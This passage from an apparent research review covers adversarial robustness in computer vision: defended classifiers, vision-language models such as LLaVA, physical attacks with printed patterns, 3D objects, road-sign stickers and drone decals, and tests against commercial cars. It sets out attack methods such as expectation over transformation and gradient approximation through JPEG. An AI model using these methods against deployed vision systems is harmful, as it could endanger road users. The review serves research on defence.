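| Data set | ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
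|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Best defended network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | Best defended network | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4 | Best defended network in the ranking | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The attack succeeds on every picture if the network has no defence. The best defended network for CIFAR-10 still misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures under attack, although its developers trained it on an extra 300 million synthetic pictures. Scores for ImageNet and CIFAR are not comparable, because ImageNet tests allow perturbations only half as large.

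The ranking also has no networks newer than 2024, and it lacks at least one stronger result from that year. In that work, Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4.

Making a network robust lowers its accuracy on clean pictures, but the size of the drop depends on which networks are compared. In the table, the best defended CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one. The ordinary network is much smaller, though, and was trained without synthetic pictures. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5%.

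Bunzel compared 186 defended networks with several kinds of ordinary network. Where published results existed for exactly the same design, the defended networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure may understate the gap, because Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes, which developers have since improved. Newer defended networks do better on clean pictures. Their average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

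### Detectors and vision-language models

RobustBench ranks only classifiers, but the same formulas work for any network with a suitable loss. A detector's loss covers the label, the confidence and the position of each box. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker can lower the confidence of every box around that person below the detector's threshold. The attack has to suppress all of these boxes because detectors usually propose many overlapping ones for a single object. Dense Adversary Generation, one of the attacks in the review by Wiyatno and colleagues, pushes many candidate boxes towards wrong labels at once.

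For a vision-language model, the loss is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words of the right answer. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that connects CLIP's image network to a language model. They then replaced the image network with adversarially trained ones, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L, and repeated the attacks. FARE is a version of CLIP with extra adversarial training on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP but was adversarially trained from the start, on captioned web pictures.

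The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures, with 500 pictures from each. The stronger attack in the last column uses several accepted answers to each question instead of one, and attacks the remaining pictures again with more precise arithmetic.

| Image network | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 8, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
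| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the language part too | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Under attack, the ordinary model described a baseball player at bat as a man in a wheelchair with luggage. Targeted attacks, which aimed at a particular false caption, succeeded almost every time. FARE keeps more than half of its clean accuracy under the weaker attack but less than a third under the stronger one (last two columns), which is another example of a weak test making a defence look more robust than it is.

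Adversarial training of the language part helped only when the image network was already robust. With ordinary CLIP as the image network, it lowered accuracy on clean pictures to about 37%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero. The language part apparently cannot compensate for an image network whose output an attacker can change at will.

Malik and colleagues also added random noise to each picture before the ordinary model processed it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models and hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures. The noise moved the internal features of an attacked picture back towards those of the original. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged the gradient over many noisy copies, but the researchers say it does not protect against an attacker who knows the whole system and adapts fully to it.

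### Adversarial errors and errors in noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the same region of misclassified inputs causes a network's errors under both random noise and attack. On this account, random noise occasionally moves an image into the region, while an attack moves it to the region's nearest point. This would explain why a network that handles random noise well can fail completely under attack.

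For a linear classifier, the link is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error in a share μ of noisy copies, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Distance means the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and for μ = 1% it equals −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is σ√*n* = 5.54 away from the original. The attack needs to move the picture only about a twenty-fourth as far, because nearly all of the noise is in directions that do not affect the answer.

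Ford and colleagues then tested the linear formula on real networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the formula's predictions. For a picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error much closer, at 0.024, where the label was "indri" (a kind of lemur). A distance estimated from the error rate for one wrong label can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

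They also used a mathematical result that holds for every classifier. If a share μ of noisy copies (less than half) are misclassified, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Any network that makes some mistakes in noise must therefore have adversarial errors close to many noisy copies. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean picture is also close to an error.

Training results also suggest that robustness to attack is linked to accuracy in noise. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate in noise, and training with noise made networks moderately more robust to attack. Several defences that relied on gradient masking did not improve accuracy in noise, so testing on noisy images can help to identify such defences. In one network for handwritten digits, however, adversarial training gave robustness to small changes without improving accuracy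 in noise.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared ordinary test errors with adversarial errors on an artificial classification task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, often on pictures that were obvious to a person. When the researchers allowed only changes that produced another valid picture for the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary mistakes on hard pictures.

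The two studies are compatible, because Kindermans and Staats compared adversarial errors with errors on clean pictures, while Ford and colleagues compared them with errors on noisy pictures. Training with Gaussian noise also had an effect similar to that 90% reduction, as Ford and colleagues would expect. Together, the results suggest that adversarial errors and noise errors often come from the same regions, which lie mostly outside the set of natural pictures.

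Even so, high accuracy on noisy images is a poor guarantee against adversarial attack. In the linear example, doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46 would require the error rate at σ = 0.1 to fall from 1% to about two in a million. A test with a few thousand noisy images could not distinguish that rate from zero.

### Adversarial training under blur, fog and compression

If adversarial errors are related to errors on ordinary corruptions, adversarial training should help with both. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of the ImageNet-C test. Compared with training on noisy images, it helped more against blur and less against noise. Both kinds of training made the network much less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

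JPEG compression can undo the protection a classifier gains from training on noise. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained classifier on ImageNet images with the strongest Gaussian noise and measured 57% accuracy. Accuracy was only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same noise followed by JPEG compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the classifier's label for one picture changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

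Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA, with ordinary and robust image networks, on images altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows the drop in captioning score from the mildest to the strongest level of each corruption, as a percentage of the score at the mildest level.

| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
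| Defocus blur | 26.6% | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| Motion blur | 21.6% | 61.4% | 47.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 58.9% | 70.1% | 51.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 31.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

Malik and colleagues emphasise that AdvXLCLIP-L withstands corruption better than earlier robust networks such as FARE, but ordinary CLIP lost far less performance than either in fog, at low contrast and under two of the three kinds of blur shown. Both robust networks lost less than ordinary CLIP under JPEG compression. The pattern was the same on a set of questions about pictures, where ordinary CLIP lost 7.8% in fog and 10.4% under compression, while AdvXLCLIP-L lost 17.8% in fog and nothing under compression.

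These percentages leave out any loss between the clean picture and the mildest level. The networks also differ in more than adversarial training, since AdvXLCLIP-L was trained separately from the start. FARE allows a closer comparison because it began as ordinary CLIP, although its extra training used only ImageNet pictures, a narrower set than CLIP's web pictures.

If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine patterns, the results for fog, contrast and compression fit the frequency account of Yin and colleagues. The robust networks should then also have coped well with blur, as the adversarially trained network did on CIFAR-10, but defocus and motion blur greatly reduced their performance. CLIP's original training may explain part of the difference, because the web pictures used in it include many blurred ones. Describing a whole scene may also require more detail than choosing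 among ten categories.

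## Whether adversarial changes survive compression, printing and a camera

Compressing an adversarial image, or printing it and photographing the print, can shift every pixel value, often by more than the attacker did. Whether the image still fools the network depends largely on how coarse the attacker's change is and whether the attacker allowed for these steps.

### The destruction rate

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced a measure for this called the destruction rate. It is the share of successful adversarial images that the network gets right again after some transformation *T*:

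$$d=\frac{\sum_{k} C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x'_k)\big)\,C\big(T(x'_k)\big)}{\sum_{k} C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x'_k)\big)}$$

Here *x* with index *k* is an original picture, *x′* is its adversarial version, and *C* is 1 if the network labels a picture correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 originals correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 80. If it labels 15 of those 60 adversarial pictures correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%.

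A low rate does not always mean that the attack survived, because the formula also counts an error as a surviving attack when the print is so poor that the network would misread even the original picture.

### Printed pages and a phone

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they knew, with the one-step gradient-sign attack, its iterated form, and an iterated attack aimed at the label with the lowest predicted probability. They printed original and altered pictures on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop the pictures.

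The experiment used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack and each value of ε. Photographing prints of the unaltered pictures lowered top-1 accuracy by 1 to 11 percentage points. The table gives the destruction rates for the altered pictures.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Iterated | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
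| Iterated, towards the least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-label attack was the most effective on image files but the least effective on photographs of prints. At ε = 16, it cut accuracy on the files to 1.0%, but accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%, only 11 points below that for unaltered prints. With the one-step attack, accuracy was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs, compared with 79.8% for unaltered prints. These figures come from small samples. The destruction rate of 12.5%, for example, is based on about 50 pictures, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 25%.

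Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to how fine the changes are. The one-step attack shifts every pixel value by the full ε. The iterated attacks adjust the picture repeatedly and produce subtler patterns that depend on exact pixel values. Suppose an attack raises one pixel by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16. A slight blur that averages the two cancels the change, but if the attack raises both by 16, the change survives.

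A second test supports this explanation. The researchers selected pictures for which the attack had worked on the file and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. With this selection, at ε = 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the one-step attack, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the iterated attack and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-label attack. The iterated attacks had apparently produced high confidence through fine adjustments that printing and photographing removed.

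They also tested distortions one at a time in software, on 1,000 pictures with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and iterated attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. These changes affect all pixels in much the same way, so the attacker's pattern stays largely intact. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% to 90% of the iterated attacks, but none of them stopped every attack.

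### The dispute over distance and angle

The phone took its photographs from roughly one position, while a car's camera views a road sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this variation makes attacks on sign detection largely harmless. They printed 100 pictures of stop signs on A4 paper, with and without adversarial changes, and photographed them from two distances. The one-step attack could change pixel values by up to 51, far more than in the earlier test. The table shows how often the detector YOLO found the sign.

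| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterated attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (searches for a small change that works) | 34% | 33% |

The iterated attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but made almost no difference at a metre and a half. The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The researchers concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over many frames.

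The evidence did not fully support the conclusion. The detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to show any effect. One attack was also stronger at that distance than closer up. When Lu and colleagues computed one-step changes for a traffic-sign classifier instead of the detector, recognition fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, probably because these patterns were coarser. They computed every change for a single view and left open whether anyone could make one that works under most viewing conditions.

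Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed within months that it was possible. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a change that works on average over many random views:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\big]<\varepsilon$$

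Here *t* is one transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or added noise, drawn at random from a chosen range *T*. *P* is the probability the network gives the attacker's chosen wrong label *y*\*, and *d* measures how different the altered and original pictures look. ε limits the average visible difference, not the change to each pixel. A pattern that works from one angle but fails from the others raises the average only slightly, so the search tends to find patterns that work from most angles.

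Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. The network assigned the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the right label 0.9% of the time. They then 3D-printed two objects with altered surfaces and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. It had labelled the unaltered versions correctly every time.

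Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial change generally has to be larger and more visible to survive a wider range of transformations. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who were among the original sceptics, reached a similar result in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They built physical signs that fooled detectors, but only with large changes.

### JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG's effect on fine adversarial patterns suggests that compressing every picture before the network sees it could be an easy defence. This can work, but it is unreliable because JPEG's rounding step can either erase a change or enlarge it. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 37 with a step of 16 rounds to 2, and the decoder restores 32. If an attack raises the coefficient to 39, it still rounds to 2 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 43, it rounds to 3 and the decoder restores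 48, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 16.

An attacker who ignores compression can't control which changes to the image it removes and which it amplifies. Attackers who know about the compression can run it themselves while computing the attack, but its rounding causes gradient masking, so they can't use the gradient to work out how to change the image.

The way around this is to use the real compression, *J*, when calculating the network's output, but to treat it as if it left the picture unchanged when calculating the gradient:

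$$\nabla_x L\big(f(J(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=J(x)}$$

The approximation is good enough because a compressed picture closely resembles the original, so brightening a pixel in the original usually brightens it in the compressed version. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have used this technique to break many defences that filter the picture first. Compression may still stop an attacker who does not expect it, but that is no evidence that it would stop a better-informed one.

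### Attacks that account for the printer

Xu and colleagues applied the same technique to printed images. They treated the printer, the phone camera and the cropping software as a single distortion. After each adjustment to the pictures, they printed a page, photographed it and used the network's output on the photograph to work out the next adjustment. The whole experiment took 113 printed pages.

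A standard ResNet-50 recognised five of the six test pictures, both as files and on paper. After an ordinary iterated attack with ε = 4, it recognised none of the six files but still recognised three of the six on paper. When the attack accounted for printing and photographing, the network recognised none on paper but three of the altered files. Most people would not notice a change of 4 steps out of 255 in a print.

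The sample is tiny, and the fall from three correct answers to none is a difference of only three pictures, all from one colour laser printer and one iPhone. Correct answers on paper also fell at the other limits, from three to two at ε = 2, from three to none at ε = 8, and from two to none at ε = 16. The experiment shows that barely visible changes can survive printing when the attacker knows the network and can test on the same equipment, but not how often they would survive another printer or camera. The effect of printed ballot patterns also varied greatly from one classifier to another.

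A simulator can replace most of the printing needed to develop an attack. In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) trained generative networks to imitate one printer and scanner, and added them to the random transformations in Athalye's method. They attacked a licence-plate detector, printed the altered pictures and photographed them with a phone. Of 19 attacks that had worked on the digital files, 14 survived when the simulator was used, compared with 11 without it.

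The second target was a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. It is harder to fool because reprinting a page adds fresh traces of the printer. On 20 documents, the ordinary attack succeeded 10% of the time. Adding random transformations raised this to 25%, and adding the simulator as well raised it to 70%.

The simulator may account for only part of the improvement, because Purnekar and colleagues also allowed larger changes when they used it. On a scale of 0 to 255, they raised the limit from 16 to 48 for the licence plates. For the printer classifier, the limit was about 8 for the ordinary attack, 38 with random transformations and 102 with the simulator. At a limit of 102, the damage is plainly visible, with a PSNR of about 13 decibels before printing. A test with equal limits would show how much the simulation contributes.

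### Decals seen from the air

Shrestha and colleagues measured how far printed colours depart from the file in order to design decals that hide vehicles from drones. They computed two decals with the same settings except for the colours allowed. One could use evenly spaced colours, as on a screen, and the other only colours that their printer had produced. They tested 11 networks on simulated vehicles with one of these decals, or an ordinary decal of the same size for comparison, on the roof or cargo bed.

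Limiting the colours did not consistently weaken the attack. The printable decal did better on three of the six networks that label every pixel from a fixed list of classes. On one of these, DeepLabv3, it hid 77.5% of the vehicles, compared with 65.5% for the decal without the colour limit and 17.3% for the ordinary decal. The printable decal did worse on a network that takes text prompts and on two of four detectors.

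The researchers suspected that muted colours produce coarser patterns that survive better, but a further experiment did not support this. Palettes with equally vivid colours did about as well as the printable one. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar vividness and lightness had success rates from 3.5% to 13.6% on one network. The hues the printer can produce seem to matter more than their vividness, and nobody yet knows why.

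The adversarial decals hid 3% to 7% of the vehicles from the detectors, but the ordinary decal hid 1% to 5%. Much of the adversarial decals' apparent effect therefore came from putting any object on the vehicle, which is why the comparison with an ordinary decal was necessary.

The printable decal was much less effective from greater heights. Against SegFormer-B0, one of the networks that label pixels, it hid 69% of the vehicles seen from nearly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate also fell from 29% at viewing angles within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. At its design height, the two-metre decal covered only about 36 pixels in each direction, so fine detail could not reach the network.

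As with the 3D-printed objects, a pattern designed to work under many conditions is less effective under any one of them. Printable decals computed separately for each simulated frame hid the vehicle in all 24 frames tested. A single decal computed for every vehicle, height and position hid the vehicle in 42% of the frames.

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above at matching scaled distances. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of 21 failures would be (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5% at *p* = 13.3%. The data therefore rule out rates well above 13.3%, but not the 12.1% that the simulation predicted.

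Even that limit may be too low, because it was calculated as if the 21 pairs of photographs were independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the limit to about 35%. One attack succeeded from a closer position outside the simulated range. The test also provides little evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, sunlight and the movement of the drone could change the result.

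### Patches and stickers on road signs

An attacker who does not need to hide the change can use a patch, a small area such as a sticker in which the colours may change by any amount. Bold shapes in strong colours survive blur and distance far better than a faint pattern, and people may mistake them for graffiti or advertising.

In the best-known example, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting black and white stickers on it. Their method, RP2, combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. Their results answered Lu's question for road signs, at least for a classifier whose weights the attacker knew.

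Later tests suggest that training can reduce the problem. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed RP2 strips covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinarily trained networks each classified one photograph from each of four distances, and 6 of the 16 answers were right. With a more robust kind of training, 12 were right. The attacker had computed the strips on other networks, so strips made for the robust ones might cause more errors. The longest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 30 kilometres per hour covers in about half a second.

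Many physical tests are similarly small. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that its altered signs still worked at various distances and angles, but they were A4 prints, much smaller than real signs.

Certified defences avoid some of the uncertainty of testing because they prove that no patch up to a given size can change the network's answer. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the answers agree. On road signs, the covers can hide the digits or symbol that distinguish one sign from another. According to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the method could guarantee the right answer for 1.7% to 4.8% of test signs with ordinary networks. Training the networks on partly covered signs raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

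### Tests on commercial cars

Attacking a commercial car is harder still, because the attacker usually cannot see the network's weights and the network is only one part of the car's software. An early study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, but a result from one system is weak evidence about others.

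Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 and 2024 model-year cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2 and two later ones, SIB and FTE. They computed the patches using two public detectors, put the patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove each car past three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

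The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, and succeeded in every run for the other two. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for patches tested on networks other than those used to compute them. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

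Wang and colleagues think that one major reason is the way the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. In such a car, a hiding attack fails if the car recognises the sign even briefly on the way. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once:

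$$S_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j,\qquad S_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

Here *pⱼ* is the attack's success rate in one of *m* short periods during which the car could store a sign. With five periods and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. The formulas treat the periods as independent. In practice, an attack that works in one frame often works in the next, so the real gap between the two attacks is probably smaller.

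The researchers then tested the three hiding attacks outdoors, at distances of up to 30 metres, on the networks they had computed them for. They used the formula to estimate how often each attack would succeed against a car with such a memory.

| Attack | Average success over all distances | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
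| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2's average success rate can be misleading because the attack's success varied with distance. It hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. A car that keeps a record of the signs it detects would almost certainly recognise the sign before reaching it.

Memory cannot explain all the failures, because the one car that did not remember signs in this way was never fooled, and the car that was fooled did remember them. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks must also matter. The low test speed of 5 mph made hiding the signs harder too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the test cars had far more time to recognise each sign than they would in traffic.

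A later result fits the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes altered signs that made cars from two leading brands display a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The attacks worked in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The researchers drove on a sunny afternoon and cleared the cars' memory between runs, so the result does not cover rain, darkness or a car that has already stored the correct sign.

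A car's dashboard may also show an object that the car does not act on. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts with printed patches that made a detector report stop signs. In several tests the detector often reported stop signs, but the car did not stop. The study does not determine why.

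## Which distortions matter most for safety-critical detection

A car's detector has to cope with darkness, weather, dirt and camera faults as well as noise, blur and compression. Published rankings of these distortions disagree, partly because the tests compare distortions of unequal strength.

### Unequal severity levels

Becker and colleagues built the benchmark COCO-Degradation by applying 59 distortions at five severity levels to the same 5,000 COCO pictures. Of the distortions, 19 follow ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 come from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 come from a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues and imitate camera and system faults. The table shows how strongly some of the distortions change the pictures at level 3. A lower PSNR or a higher LPIPS means a larger change.

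| Distortion at level 3 | Collection | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet-C | 26.7 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C | 22.9 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur | Picture quality | 27.4 | 0.16 |
| Defocus blur | ImageNet-C | 22.2 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur | ImageNet-C | 20.2 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet-C | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| Fog | ImageNet-C | 12.3 | 0.31 |
| Dirt on the lens | Camera faults | 15.2 | 0.22 |

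At the same nominal level, Gaussian noise has about 12 times the mean squared error of JPEG compression. If a detector loses more accuracy to noise than to JPEG at level 3, the reason may be only that the noise changed the image more. Two distortions with the same name can also differ, as the two versions of Gaussian blur do. Which distortion counts as larger also depends on the measure, since fog changes the pixel values more than noise does but has a lower LPIPS.

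Some measurements for the picture-quality collection look wrong. The PSNR for its mildest JPEG compression is 4.9 decibels, although replacing any photograph with plain mid-grey would give at least 6. Five of its 24 distortions, including colour shift, apparently left the pictures unchanged at every level, yet a monitor built by the same group distinguished colour-shifted pictures from clean ones almost perfectly.

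The benchmark includes results for the detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C distortions generally reduced mAP more than the picture-quality ones. This is unsurprising, because Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the ImageNet-C distortions to stress networks, while the picture-quality distortions were meant to cover the range that people notice.

The camera and system faults also caused abrupt failures that the other two collections hardly represent. This may be partly because the measured strength of these faults does not always increase gradually. The simulated fault in the data cable increases the squared error more than tenfold between levels 1 and 2, and a broken sensor does about the same damage at all five levels. A system that relies on a gradual decline in accuracy would give little warning of such failures. Becker and colleagues also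 note that some detectors stay fairly accurate up to level 5 and then deteriorate sharply, so a test that stops there can miss the point of failure.

Matching the distortions by pixel error would not make the rankings reliable either. Michaelis and colleagues found that, across 15 corruptions on PASCAL VOC, detectors tended to keep slightly more of their accuracy under corruptions with larger pixel errors (a correlation of 0.45). Impulse noise does great damage even though it changes only some pixels. Fog and brightness change nearly every pixel but leave most local structure intact.

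### Weather, darkness and dirt on the road

Street scenes are harder than most test pictures because they contain many small objects. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector in 2019, on three data sets altered by the 15 corruptions. Across all corruptions and severity levels, the detector kept an average of 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and only 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes.

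They also tested it on simulated fog and on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Condition | Comparison | mAP before | mAP after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions, average | Clean Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Light simulated fog | Clean Cityscapes | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% |
| Dense simulated fog | Clean Cityscapes | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |
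| Night | Day, BDD100K | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |
| Snow | Clear weather, BDD100K | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| Rain | Clear weather, BDD100K | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |

The first row includes noise and blur much stronger than most cars ever encounter, so it does not show that they are more dangerous than darkness. Many of the "rainy" pictures in the last row show only a wet road, so rain could still be dangerous.

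Fog does most harm at a distance. The share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is

$$t=e^{-\beta d}$$

where *d* is the distance in metres and β the density of the fog. In the dense fog of the table, β is 0.02 per metre, so a pedestrian keeps 67% of the contrast at 20 metres but only 37% at 50 metres. In the light fog, with β = 0.005, the figure at 50 metres is 78%.

Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures, as in the earlier texture experiments, raised the score in dense fog from 18.7% to 26.2%, but raised the score at night by only 1 point.

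A more recent test on driving images produced a different ranking. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) simulated 12 distortions on images from the KITTI driving set, varying the severity of each from 0 to 1. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) Aher counted a failure when YOLOv8n, a small detector, lost a fifth of its mAP.

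Fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, compression and dirt on the lens all caused failures at some severity. Sensor noise, defocus blur, glare, darkened corners and wrong exposure did not at any severity tested. In Dodge and Karam's 2016 test, by contrast, noise and blur reduced accuracy most, and compression mattered only at very low quality.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Compression caused a failure only near the top of Aher's scale, which fits the sharp declines at low quality in other studies and the teleoperation tests, where bicycles nearly disappeared. The strongest noise on that scale may have been milder than Dodge and Karam's. The defocus result is odd, however, because mAP tended to rise with blur.

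### Misses, false alarms and small areas of damage

Even a reliable ranking of distortions by mAP would be a poor ranking of danger, because mAP does not account for the consequences of errors. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* that missing a pedestrian is generally worse than detecting one who isn't there. A miss can lead to a collision with an unprotected person. A false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision, in which the bodywork protects the people inside.

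Misses are also harder to catch than false alarms. If the camera's detector reports a pedestrian, the car can check that spot with another sensor, but if the detector misses one, the car has no reported location to check. Kees and colleagues limit their argument to cars that drive without constant supervision, because in simpler systems the driver remains responsible for braking. Even for those cars, treating misses as worse than false alarms is a simplification, since needless hard braking on a motorway can also kill.

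The location of the damage matters as much as its type. Suppose a dirty droplet on the lens covers a distant stop sign with a blot of 60 by 60 pixels in a full-HD frame, changing each pixel value there by 100. The blot covers 0.17% of the frame, so the PSNR is about 36 decibels, which normally indicates a good picture. A thin haze that shifts every pixel value by 20 gives a PSNR of about 22 decibels, but the sign remains easy to read.

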